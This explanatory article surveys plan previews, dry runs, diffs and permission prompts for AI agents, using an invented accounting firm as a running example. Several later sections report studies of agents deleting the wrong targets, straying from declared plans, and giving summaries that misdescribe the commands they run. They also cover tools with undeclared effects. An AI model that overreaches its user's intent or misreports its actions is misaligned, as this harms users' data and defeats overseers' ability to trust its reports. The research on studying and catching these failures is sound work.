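# Plan previews and dry runs: whether they help people understand what an AI agent will do

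## What plan previews, dry runs and diffs are

A plan preview is a description of what an AI agent will do that a person reads before the agent acts. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task using tools such as files, web browsers, email or payments. The reader can usually approve, change or refuse the work. Previews are now standard in programming tools. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and VSCode among those with a "Plan Mode", in which user and agent settle a plan before work starts. Microsoft has since added one to Excel. Besides written plans, the main forms of preview are the dry run, which rehearses the work without doing it, and the diff, which lists the exact changes.

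### Why an agent's actions are hard to foresee

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's is more useful here, because the model's control over its own process is what makes a preview worth having. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which the model follows a path that programmers set in code. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix a path beforehand, so people tend to use agents for work whose course they cannot foresee.

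Ordinary software and older automation leave less room for surprise than coding agents do. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts coding agents with compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Unlike a compiler, a coding agent has to infer what the request left unsaid, and it works in an environment that earlier steps have changed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Those machines largely executed goals or instructions that a human had specified, whereas a coding agent has much more freedom over how to do the job.

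Suppose the manager of a small accounting firm types, "Clear the old client files out of the shared folder." The manager hasn't specified what counts as old, or whether a file's age depends on when it was last changed or last opened. "Clear out" could mean delete or move. A colleague would know what the manager meant, or would ask. An agent may ask too, but if it doesn't, it has to decide each point before it can act, and it may decide differently next time.

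Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, explain where the variation comes from. Earlier digital assistants matched a simple command, such as setting an alarm for 8 am, to one ready-made skill. People now give agents much broader goals in everyday language, which is often incomplete or ambiguous, and the agent must reason through many steps. The underlying model's output is also partly random. Even if the model always returned the same output for the same input, the agent could take a different course on each run, because every action changes the environment in which it chooses the next one. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which some people hesitated to give an instruction at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

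### Plans, dry runs and diffs

A plan is a written list of the steps an agent intends to take. In Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet prototype, the agent can read the workbook but not edit it while planning. It asks clarifying questions where the request seems ambiguous, then presents at most seven one-sentence steps with no low-level technical detail. The user can add, remove, reorder or rewrite steps, and the agent edits the workbook only after the user presses a button to execute the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used more detailed plans, with up to three levels of sub-steps, and the agent later turned each top-level step into a single action, such as creating an alarm.

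Shape of AI's *Action plan*, a guide for interface designers, distinguishes advisory plans, which the user can read but need not approve, from contractual plans, which block the work until the user confirms. Waiting for approval takes time, but it lets the user stop a mistaken run before it starts.

A dry run computes or simulates the effects of actions without carrying them out. The phrase seems to come from American fire departments, which practised turning out without pumping water. In computing, the idea is much older than AI agents. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a command for removing stray files, and its dry-run option lists what the command would remove without removing it. PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, has a similar switch called -WhatIf. *PowerShell Basics* (Bender, 2019) says the switch lists the actions and the objects they would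 affect, and makes no changes. Microsoft's *WhatIf, Confirm, and ValidateOnly switches* recommends such switches especially for commands that act on whatever a filter returns. An administrator running one of these commands has written a rule but has not seen which items it will select. Someone who gives an agent a loosely worded request is in much the same position, except that the agent also writes the rule.

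A diff lists the exact differences between the present state and the proposed one. The name comes from a program that Douglas McIlroy and others developed at Bell Labs in the 1970s to compare two text files and report the lines that differ. Programmers still read code changes this way, often after an agent has edited the files. A diff is a preview only if its changes have not yet taken effect.

### Permission prompts and review afterwards

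A permission prompt is a request to approve one action just before it runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that ask software practitioners whether an agent may run a command, modify a file or reach an outside resource. The agent chooses these actions as it works. Unlike a plan, which covers the whole job before it begins, a prompt covers only the next action and appears mid-task, when some of the work may already be done. PowerShell has long offered both previews and prompts. O'Reilly's *Professional Windows PowerShell* pairs -WhatIf, which previews changes, with -Confirm, which lets the user decide on each one separately. Because prompts repeat, they are also subject to habituation, meaning that people pay less attention after seeing similar requests many times.

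Prompts tend to be about whether the agent is allowed to do something, not whether the user wanted it done. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should keep the two separate. For example, the accounting firm's agent may well have permission to delete anything in the shared folder. If it deletes the firm's letter templates along with the client files, it has done more than the user requested without exceeding its permissions. This is called overreach.

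Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before delegating, planning with the agent, watching it work, and checking the finished work. Plans belong to the second kind. The developers talked most about checking finished work. This suits code, since a developer can often discard a bad edit, but it suits payments and sent emails much less well because they are harder to undo.

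A single product can combine these. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its users can edit the plan before the run, must approve irreversible actions during it, and get a summary with the final answer at the end. "The user approved it" could therefore refer to different events, and an auditor should ask which one.

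### The shared folder, previewed three ways

Suppose the accounting firm's agent shows the manager a plan (this and everything else about the firm is invented):

1. Look through the client folders in the shared folder.
2. Identify old files that the firm no longer needs.
3. Copy anything important to the archive.
4. Delete the old files.
5. Remove empty folders and email a summary to the team.

The manager can read this in a few seconds and learn that the agent has taken "clear out" to mean delete. If the manager wanted the files moved instead, step 4 is easy to change. The manager may also not have expected the email to the team. But the plan doesn't show how much the agent would delete, and somebody has to decide what "old", "important" and "no longer needs" mean.

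A dry run of the same job might produce this:

```
Files to delete:                      1,840 (in 46 client folders)
  copied to the archive first:          212
  opened in the last month:              37
Empty folders to remove:                 31
Changes made so far:                   none
```

The manager now knows how many files would be deleted, and can work out that 1,628 of them have no copy in the archive. The most useful count is the 37 files opened last month, because files in current use probably should not be deleted. But the counts do not identify those files or show whether a member of staff or a backup program opened them. The output also no longer mentions the email, because this dry run covered only the folder.

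The diff begins like this, with a minus sign for whatever would disappear and a plus sign for whatever would be new:

```
- Clients/Harlow/2019/tax-return.xlsx
+ Archive/Harlow/2019/tax-return.xlsx
- Clients/Harlow/2019/cover-letter.docx
- Clients/Ostrow/2021/lease-signed.pdf
- Clients/Ostrow/2021/
```

Another 2,078 lines follow. Anyone at the firm who knows that the Ostrow lease is in dispute would stop at the fourth line, and neither the plan nor the dry run could have prompted that. But they have to reach that line first, and the lease might have been anywhere in the list. This diff doesn't show when the files were last used. It also can't show old files that the agent overlooked, because a diff leaves out anything unchanged.

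All three previews omit the rule the agent applied, which was to treat any file unchanged for three years as old. The rule is plausible but bad for this firm, because a signed lease never changes, however often people consult it. The problem also occurs outside this invented example. In preliminary research for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants noticed and questioned an agent's implicit decisions only after the agent had carried them out. The resulting prototype therefore shows an editable list of such decisions next to the planned actions.

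The manager is also relying on fidelity, which is how closely the agent's actions match the preview. If a colleague adds files to the folder between the dry run and the real run, the count of 1,840 may be out of date.

### Three jobs for a preview

Designers most often describe plan previews as a way to correct the agent. Kumar and colleagues say that reviewing a plan helps catch wrong assumptions early. In their example, a user removes a debt payments category from a household budget before the agent builds it. Correcting a plan takes a lot of effort because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, people have to find and define a problem before they can fix it.

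A preview may also help a person predict what will happen. Bansal and colleagues want users to form an accurate mental model of how an agent will behave, partly so that users know how much to rely on it. A preview that helps someone correct a plan may not help them predict its effects, and vice versa. The manager might notice the Ostrow lease and save it without realizing that 1,839 other files will be removed. Or the manager might understand the whole proposal but approve it because they don't know about the dispute.

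Plans can also be used to record approval. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that organisations and regulators increasingly treat human oversight of agents as a matter of accountability, and that the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A contractual plan produces convenient evidence that a particular person pressed "approve" at a particular time, but the log entry is the same whether that person studied the diff for an hour or never opened it.

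Studies measure different ones of these jobs, and evidence that a preview does one is weak evidence that it does the others. For correction, the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of flawed or dangerous proposals that reviewers reject or correct. Because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every flaw, testers also need to count false alarms, which are sound proposals, or sound steps in them, that a reviewer marks as wrong. Testers can measure prediction by asking people what the agent will do and comparing their answers with what it does.

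Calibrated trust means trusting a proposal when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. To measure this, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted a plan to give a correct outcome, and had experts rate the same plan from 1 to 5. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The standard is strict, since participants ought to have distrusted even a plan that covered every requirement but had one wrong detail, such as an incorrect amount, because it rated at most 4. The score also measures an attitude, which He and colleagues keep separate from reliance, meaning what people actually do, because someone can doubt a plan and still click "approve".

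In a hypothetical example, the manager reviews 20 proposals, 8 of them flawed, and approves exactly those that seem trustworthy. If the manager rejects 6 of the flawed proposals and 3 of the sound ones, the detection rate is 75%, there are 3 false alarms, and trust is calibrated in 15 of the 20 cases. A manager who approved all 20 without reading them would detect no flaws but still score 12 out of 20 on calibrated trust, or 19 out of 20 if only one proposal were flawed. A high score for calibrated trust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals were flawed.

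## Producing a preview: written plans, simulated runs and lists of changes

The manager's three previews of the shared folder would come from different sources. A language model writes the plan and may omit steps or describe them badly. The file counts and the diff would normally come from ordinary software that follows fixed rules. The previews a designer can offer therefore depend on the agent's tools. Some have a built-in dry-run mode, while others, such as email, offer no way to try an action without performing it.

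### Drafting a plan

Most plan modes follow roughly the sequence that Anthropic describes for Claude Code, its coding agent. The user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by typing /plan before a request. The agent then reads files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, to learn how the project works. It writes a plan for the user to review but doesn't edit the source code. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work while a second model screens its actions, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

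Exploring matters because an agent that drafts a plan from the request alone is largely guessing. Once it has looked through the accounting firm's folder, it can write that it will delete files from 46 client folders, rather than only that it will delete old files.

Exploring can still do harm, though, since shell commands can delete files as well as list them. In most Claude Code sessions, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. During planning, either the second model reviews shell commands or the user has to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. But in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, Claude Code drops nearly all of these controls and relies almost entirely on the model's instructions to keep planning read-only. Anyone buying a tool with a plan mode should ask whether the software prevents changes during planning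 or the model is only instructed not to make them.

The keyboard shortcut Shift+Tab switches plan mode on and off, but pressing it while the approval prompt is open approves the plan, so a user could approve a plan by accident.

Some designers move the plan out of the terminal, the text window in which many coding agents run. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser page that shows each step as a card labelled by type, such as a file operation or a tool call. The user can edit, reorder or remove cards. In one demonstration, Claude Code had to plan the training of an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it began by asking which programming framework to use, before the user could see any later steps. In AgentClick, the user saw the whole sequence and added two requirements, about how often to save the model and about keeping the graphics processor busy. The agent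 then carried out the amended plan.

Zhuang and colleagues present these demonstrations as illustrations and ran no controlled user study. The demonstrations show that people can correct a plan this way, but not that reviewers catch more mistakes. AgentClick is easy to install because it connects to an agent through written instruction files and requires no change to the agent's code. But this probably also means that the agent waits for approval only as long as it follows those instructions.

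Companies give similar advice on when a plan is worthwhile. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends one for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. Notion, whose agent edits documents and databases, recommends planning when a request has several steps and can be read in more than one way, or when the agent will edit several pages. Planning takes the user's time, and Salesforce points out that it also uses up context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

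The emphasis on ambiguity seems right, since users can often tell from a plan that the agent has misunderstood their request. If the request is clear but nobody knows which items it will affect, the user needs a dry run.

### Research agents and browser agents

Research agents search many sources and write a report, and their plans carry less risk than a coding agent's. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can review and change the proposed plan before the research begins, and can interrupt later to change its focus. The agent can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but doesn't write to them, so a bad plan mostly wastes time. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* gives five to ten minutes as the typical time for a report, so a bad plan in Gemini would usually waste about that long. Gemini users can press "Edit plan" to change the plan, and the research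 begins when they press "Start research".

Software developers who build on the same kind of agent get a less obvious control. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* explains that a developer has to request a plan by turning on a setting called collaborative planning, or the agent starts the research immediately. While the setting is on, each follow-up message revises the plan. A follow-up message sent with the setting off or omitted approves the plan and starts the research. So if a developer's program sends the user's comment "less history, please" but omits the setting, the agent will treat the objection as approval.

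Browser agents' mistakes can do more harm, because these agents can fill in forms and press buttons on live websites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of its browser agent's side panel. In the older version's manual mode, the agent proposes a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will follow. Once the user approves the plan, the agent can act on the listed sites without asking at every step, but it must ask before visiting any other site, downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

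The newer panel has no plan to approve. In manual mode, the agent may ask a question or two, then requests approval before each action. By default, it works in an automatic mode that screens actions for safety and interrupts the user only when needed. Anthropic is moving subscribers from the older panel to the newer one, so many people who once approved a plan now rely on screening. The screening looks for problems such as stolen data and hostile instructions hidden in web pages, but it may miss mistakes in the task itself, such as a hotel booked for the wrong week.

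Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research system, makes planning more collaborative than most products do. In an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a user buying tickets to local museums can change the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' official websites to third parties. Plans are typically useful for this kind of change, which expresses a preference the user might not have thought to mention before seeing the plan. The user can also take over the browser if the agent gets stuck.

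### When nobody answers

Some agents start work even if the user never responds to the plan. In mid-2026, Cognition's *Interactive Planning* page stated that its coding agent, Devin, would by default wait thirty seconds for feedback and then proceed. Users could change this in the settings, or press "Wait for my approval" on a complex task. Cognition has since replaced that page with a general guide to uses for Devin, so the default may have changed.

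Thirty seconds is only long enough to read about 120 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, and Devin's detailed plans often include code for the user to inspect. The timer also blurs the distinction between advisory and contractual plans. Shape of AI cites Devin as an example of the contractual kind, but under this default the agent has to wait only if the user reacts in time.

Google's coding agent, Jules, also uses a timer. Its plans show a description of the work, steps the user can expand, and any assumptions. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve the plan itself, but it doesn't give the length of the timer. Automatic approval is less risky than it sounds because Jules works on a cloned copy of the project in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the user's own.

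In January 2026 Google added a second agent that criticises and improves plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, but doesn't give the original failure rate. If the rate was 20%, a 9.5% fall would bring it to about 18%. This is a useful gain in task success, but if a request is ambiguous, the critic has no more information about what the user meant than the agent that wrote the plan.

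In Cursor, another coding tool, a timer can cause the agent to skip planning. Switching to *Plan Mode* can require the user's approval, and a reply in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explained that the approval request expires after 15 seconds. If the user misses it while working in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, even if their message asked for a plan. The reply advises choosing Plan mode before sending the message.

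A timer may be reasonable for work on a copy that the user can discard, but it is hard to defend for anything irreversible. In either case, the log should record whether a person approved or the timer expired.

### Dry runs that compute the result

An agent can use several rehearsal methods that engineers developed for their own work. Their advantage is that separate software, rather than the agent, works out what the agent's proposed change would do.

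Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, manages cloud servers, storage and networks. An engineer or an agent writes a configuration that describes what should exist. Terraform's plan command reads the current settings of everything it manages, compares them with the configuration, and lists what it would create, change or destroy to make the two match. Suppose the accounting firm keeps its archive in a storage container, or "bucket", rented from Amazon, and the agent wants to give the bucket a clearer name. Shortened, the preview would look like this:

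```
# aws_s3_bucket.archive must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_s3_bucket" "archive" {
      ~ bucket = "firm-archive" -> "client-archive"  # forces replacement
      ~ id     = "firm-archive" -> (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Amazon buckets can't be renamed, so Terraform would destroy the old bucket and create another with the new name. A written plan saying "Rename the archive" would hide this. The words "known after apply" mark a value that Terraform will not have until the new bucket exists.

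The preview also doesn't list the files inside the bucket, because Terraform manages the bucket but not its contents. Nor does it check whether Amazon will allow the deletion. Amazon doesn't allow a bucket to be deleted while it still contains files, so the real run would normally stop with an error. But if someone had already set Terraform to empty the bucket first, the run would delete the archive, and the last line of the preview would still read "1 to destroy".

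Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers, can use the real system to preview a change. In a server-side dry run, the user or agent sends the proposed change to the server that controls the group. The server checks that the sender has permission, fills in default values, applies the organisation's own rules and returns the result without storing it. Kubernetes also has a client-side dry run, which only prints what it would have sent, so it can't show whether the server would refuse the change. Some organisations' rules call outside programs that might act on what they receive. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would call one of these programs unless the program's owner has declared that it has no side effects in a dry run.

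A successful server-side dry run in Kubernetes means only that the server would accept the change. Kubernetes starts software only after storing a change, so the dry run can't show that a program will crash on startup or that no server has room for it.

Databases allow a more direct rehearsal, in which the agent carries out the real command and then takes it back. If the manager asks an agent to remove duplicate invoices from a PostgreSQL database, the agent could run:

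```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM invoices WHERE status = 'duplicate'
  RETURNING invoice_no, client, amount;
ROLLBACK;
```

BEGIN opens a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. The database deletes the invoices and lists each one, and ROLLBACK restores them. Other users never see the deletion, but a colleague who tries to edit one of the invoices has to wait until the transaction ends. An agent that held the transaction open while the manager read the list could therefore block other staff. If the agent rolls back before asking the manager, nobody has to wait, but the data may change before the real run.

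Some effects also survive a rollback. A rollback can't undo anything the database has triggered outside itself, such as an email. In PostgreSQL, a rehearsal that adds invoices permanently uses up automatic invoice numbers, which leaves gaps that an accountant may later have to explain. The MySQL database makes some commands permanent immediately, including the one that deletes a whole table, so an agent that rehearsed that command inside a transaction would actually delete the table.

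An agent that works on files can do the whole job on a copy. Copying a large folder takes time and disk space, so Linux offers an overlay instead. The agent can read the original files but not alter them, and a separate layer stores every new or changed file and a marker for each deletion. To the agent, the combination looks like an ordinary folder. When the agent finishes, a reviewer can compare the layer with the original files and apply or discard the changes. Programmers can get much the same result with Git by letting an agent work on a separate branch, a parallel version of the project.

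Running an agent on a copy has a large advantage over the other methods because it includes the choices the agent makes in response to what it finds along the way. Terraform and Kubernetes preview a change that somebody has already specified. Using a copy requires a full run of the agent, and the designer also has to cut off the network, because otherwise an email sent from inside the copy would reach a real person.

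Any of these methods can produce a diff, because a diff only requires the versions before and after a change. Terraform's list of changes is a kind of diff, and a file-system copy provides one for every file the agent touched. AgentClick's review page shows a diff of code with a plain-language explanation and a list of the affected files, and lets the user approve some changes and return others. A diff suits work where each change matters and a reviewer would recognise a wrong one. For the 1,840 files in the shared folder, a dry run's counts would be a better starting point, with the diff available for looking up a particular client.

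### Effects predicted by a language model

Many tools have no dry run. A designer can then ask a language model what an action would do and show the answer to the user. Researchers call a system that makes such predictions a world model. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, starts from the standard definition, which amounts to this:

```
predicted next state = WM(present state, action)
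```

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) extends the idea of a world model beyond physical states, so that an agent might use one to predict what a command would return, or whether a plan is safe to run, before committing to it. One motive is that mistakes in the real environment can be hard to undo. The paper's examples include web agents that submit, delete or send something by mistake.

A model's prediction is produced differently from a dry run. When PostgreSQL lists the invoices that a command deletes, it has applied the real command to the real data. A model may have access to only part of the data, and it estimates the result from patterns in its training and whatever information the designer has given it. It could write "about 1,800 files" without having counted any, and the sentence would look the same as one based on a true count. However, a model can predict effects that no dry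 run covers. For example, it might point out that clients' saved links to their documents will stop working.

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than none. The paper is mainly about helping agents choose and learn, and an agent that acts on a bad prediction may get a correction from the environment, but a person who approves an irreversible action because of one gets no correction in time. It makes sense to take numbers and names from tools where possible, use the predictor only for consequences that no tool can compute, and label those as predictions. For actions that do have a dry run, a designer can also check the predictor against the computed results.

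### Actions that nobody can rehearse

Some actions take effect outside the systems that the agent's designer controls. An email can't be unsent once it has arrived, and Gmail's "Undo Send" works by holding the message back for up to thirty seconds. Payment companies offer test modes with imaginary cards, which show that the software works but not whether a particular customer's bank will accept a real charge. A temporary hold on a card is closer to a rehearsal, but it ties up the customer's money and may appear on their statement. Nobody can rehearse how other people will respond, so the firm's agent can't find out in advance whether a message will offend a client.

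What the designer can show is the action itself, complete and exact. The agent's plan for the shared folder ended with "email a summary to the team". Before sending it, the agent could show this:

```
To:       All staff list (14 people, 2 outside the firm)
Subject:  Old client files deleted
Text:     I have deleted 1,840 old files from the shared folder.
          212 of them are in the archive. Please tell me by
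          Friday if you need any of the others back.
```

The manager can now see two problems that the phrase "the team" had hidden. Two recipients don't work at the firm, and the message offers to restore 1,628 files that have no copy. For a payment, the equivalent details are the payee, the account, the amount and the currency. The designer should take these from the data the agent is about to submit. If a model writes a separate summary for the reviewer, a mistake may appear in the summary or the payment but not both.

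AgentClick shows the user an email conversation and the draft reply together. The user can edit or delete a paragraph or ask for a rewrite, and has to confirm before the agent sends anything. In one demonstration, a user opened a draft on a phone, changed a paragraph and confirmed, and an agent on a distant server then sent the email.

The software also has to recognise such actions when they come up. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, while scrolling a page never is, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", because it could open a menu or place an order, and a language model decides whether to ask the user. If the model wrongly judges a click harmless, the agent goes ahead without asking. Anthropic's guide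 to its browser agent sets a blunter rule, prohibiting purchases, financial trades and permanent deletions even if the user has approved them.

### A review bundle for network operations

The people who run large computer networks have thought harder than most about what to put in front of a reviewer, since one wrong setting can cut off thousands of users. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose that the reviewer of an agent's work should receive a bundle of six items in place of a chat transcript. Suppose an online service slows down after an update, and an agent proposes to switch off a new feature. The bundle might contain:

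- **Diff:** the setting for the feature changes from on to off.
- **Preconditions:** the feature is still on, and nobody else is changing the service.
- **Checks:** automatic tests have confirmed that the change breaks none of the organisation's rules.
- **Staged rollout:** the change applies to 1% of users first, then 10%, then everyone.
- **Rollback triggers:** if errors rise above a set level, the system restores the old setting.
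- **Evidence:** links lead to the measurements that made the agent blame the feature.

The six headings come from Bilal and colleagues, but the details here are invented. Most of the items deal with a weakness of diffs. A network can fail during the change from the old state to the new one even if both states are sound. Because devices don't all update at once, traffic may briefly loop or get lost. Bilal and colleagues therefore want the network's safety rules to hold at every stage of a rollout, not only at the end. The staged rollout and the rollback triggers also allow for mistakes that nobody could have seen in the preview. An accounting firm could do something similar by having its agent clear one client's folder, then waiting a week before it clears the other 45.

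Bilal and colleagues also suggest a score that helps decide whether an agent should be allowed to go ahead:

```
Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)
```

Blast is the change's potential impact, Novelty is how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how well the tests exercise the settings it touches. The organisation chooses the weights α, β and γ, and the risk limit above which the system refuses to act. Suppose all three weights are 1, and a change scores 0.1 for Blast and 0.2 for Novelty. If the tests cover 30% of the settings it touches, its risk is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0. Raising coverage to 90% would lower the same change's risk to 0.4. A reviewer who sees only that a change "passed all tests" cannot tell these cases apart.

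*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after online services, recommends a similar procedure, with a dry run where one is available. It adds that someone should define in advance what a healthy service will look like after the work, because a tool can report success when the service hasn't recovered. This definition would be useful in the bundle, which gives the reviewer ways to recognise failure but doesn't define success.

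The evidence for the bundle comes mostly from long experience with its separate parts, and much less from trials of the whole. In their review of the research, Bilal and colleagues found 13 working AI systems. Five could propose or make changes, but none had been evaluated across the full sequence of proposal, independent checks, execution and rollback. They also caution that automatic checks cover only the rules and conditions written into them, and that the bundle does not by itself lead to good approvals. The bundle takes longer to read than a plan, and a reviewer may well look only at the diff during an outage.

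### The kinds of preview compared

| Preview | What it shows | What it costs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | How the agent has understood the request, and the steps it intends to take | A short wait and a few minutes of reading | How many items each step affects, unless the agent has counted them |
| Terraform plan | Each managed object that Terraform would create, change or destroy | Writing the desired state as a configuration | Contents of objects, values assigned later, refusals by the cloud provider |
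| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Whether the server would accept a change, and in what final form | Little, where the system supports it | Whether the software will start and work |
| Rolled-back database transaction | The rows that the real command affects | Delays for other users while it is open | Effects outside the database |
| File-system copy | Every file that a complete run changes | A full run, plus storage for the changes | Effects on other systems and people |
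| Diff | Each exact change | Reading time that grows with the number of changes | Anything left unchanged, and any trouble on the way to the end point |
| Model's prediction | Likely consequences that no tool can compute | An extra use of the model, and the risk of a confident mistake | Whether the prediction is right |
| Exact message or payment | The recipient, and the full text or amount | An interruption each time | How the recipient will respond |
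| Review bundle | A diff with its preconditions, checks, rollout, rollback triggers and evidence | A good deal of engineering, and a longer read | Problems that nobody wrote a check for |

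## Checking that the preview matches what the agent does

A preview informs the manager only if the agent then does what it shows. The agent can depart from the preview by adding a step or by skipping one, and skipping a step isn't always safer. If the accounting firm's agent skips the archive step and then deletes the old files, it has taken only actions listed in the plan, but the firm has lost the 212 files it meant to keep.

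### Where mismatches come from

Some steps are too vague to be true or false. "Delete the old files" fits many different actions, so an agent can do what the step says and still delete the wrong files. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle vague targets. It tested five combinations of coding tool and model on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting stale branches, with each job worded in 32 ways. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects, that rate fell to 8.6%, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents were about as likely to go ahead when the possible damage was greater.

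These were users' instructions, not steps in a plan, and nobody was there to confirm the actions. An agent that wrote its own vague step may keep track of what it meant, but the person who approved the step can't know which of the possible actions they approved.

The world can also change between the preview and the run. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied the logs of seven of their own projects, in which Claude Code had to declare the files each task would change. In one project, a cloud-sync program sent a whole folder of the work to the trash. In another, they edited a book chapter online while the agent was writing to it. At the accounting firm, a colleague might correct an old tax return ten minutes after the dry run. The return would no longer count as old, but a saved list of files to delete would still include it.

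A dry run may leave out some effects. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested an agent making a Git commit, which records changes in a project's history. The project had a hook, a small script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and the hook added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a scratch file that wasn't in the approved command. In eight of those nine, the agent ran the command exactly as approved. Git's dry run for commits doesn't run hooks, so it would have shown the scratch file as excluded. Wang planted the hook, so the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary projects.

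Agents also change course when they meet an obstacle. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can call its planner again for a revised plan if, for example, a failed test reveals a deeper problem. Replanning is sensible, but the user approved the earlier plan. If the firm's archive disk fills up after 150 files, the agent could stop, compress the remaining files, or delete them without a copy, and the manager's plan doesn't cover any of these.

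Even when the agent runs exactly the command it proposed, the summary shown to the user may misdescribe it:

```
Summary:  Delete client files that nobody has used for three years
Command:  find Clients -type f -mtime +1095 -delete
```

The command selects files by when they last changed, not when anyone last used them. Wang checked Claude Code for a cruder mismatch and found that in 2 of 20 runs the description didn't name the file that the command touched. This count came from an automatic word match, so it doesn't include descriptions that name the right file but misstate what will happen to it.

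Finally, a tool may do more or less than its description states. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which suppliers describe their tools in ordinary language. The agent plans from these descriptions and can't see the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them, and 9.93% did not match. The most common fault was that a tool's description included something its code didn't do, which would make a preview overstate what the tool will do. Undeclared effects are worse for a reviewer. In one of the paper's examples, a tool described as a weather query also stores the city the user asked about and updates the user's profile. A developer can cause this by adding a feature and forgetting to update the description.

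### How often agents depart from a stated plan

Few researchers have directly measured whether agents' actions match their previews. In the closest test, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), each agent wrote a plan, was given it back as text, and chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as faithful only if every step the program could score happened in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed.

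Oota and colleagues report that agents kept to their plans in about 22–45% of runs on three of the four sets of tasks: simulated household chores, software repairs and website use. However, their detailed results include one model at 12% on software repairs. On the fourth set, WebArena, which also involves websites, the range was 42–68%. Agents kept to longer plans much less often. On one set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of plans with up to three steps, 39% of those with four or five, and 10% of those with eight to ten.

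Under this counting rule, a run is unfaithful if the agent skips a step that has become unnecessary, such as searching a second cupboard after finding the mug in the first. But a run would pass if the agent completed every step in order and also emptied an unrelated folder. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly with the program and hardly better with each other, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Auditors should expect some dispute over whether an agent followed its plan unless the plan's steps are specific enough to check.

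Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, but in their study the researchers supplied the plan. The standard version had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. Their score, with its parts renamed here, is:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × restraint)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share of the planned phases that it first reached in the right sequence. Restraint falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a restraint of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63. That score is generous for an agent that never ran a test, so it helps to ask for the three parts separately.

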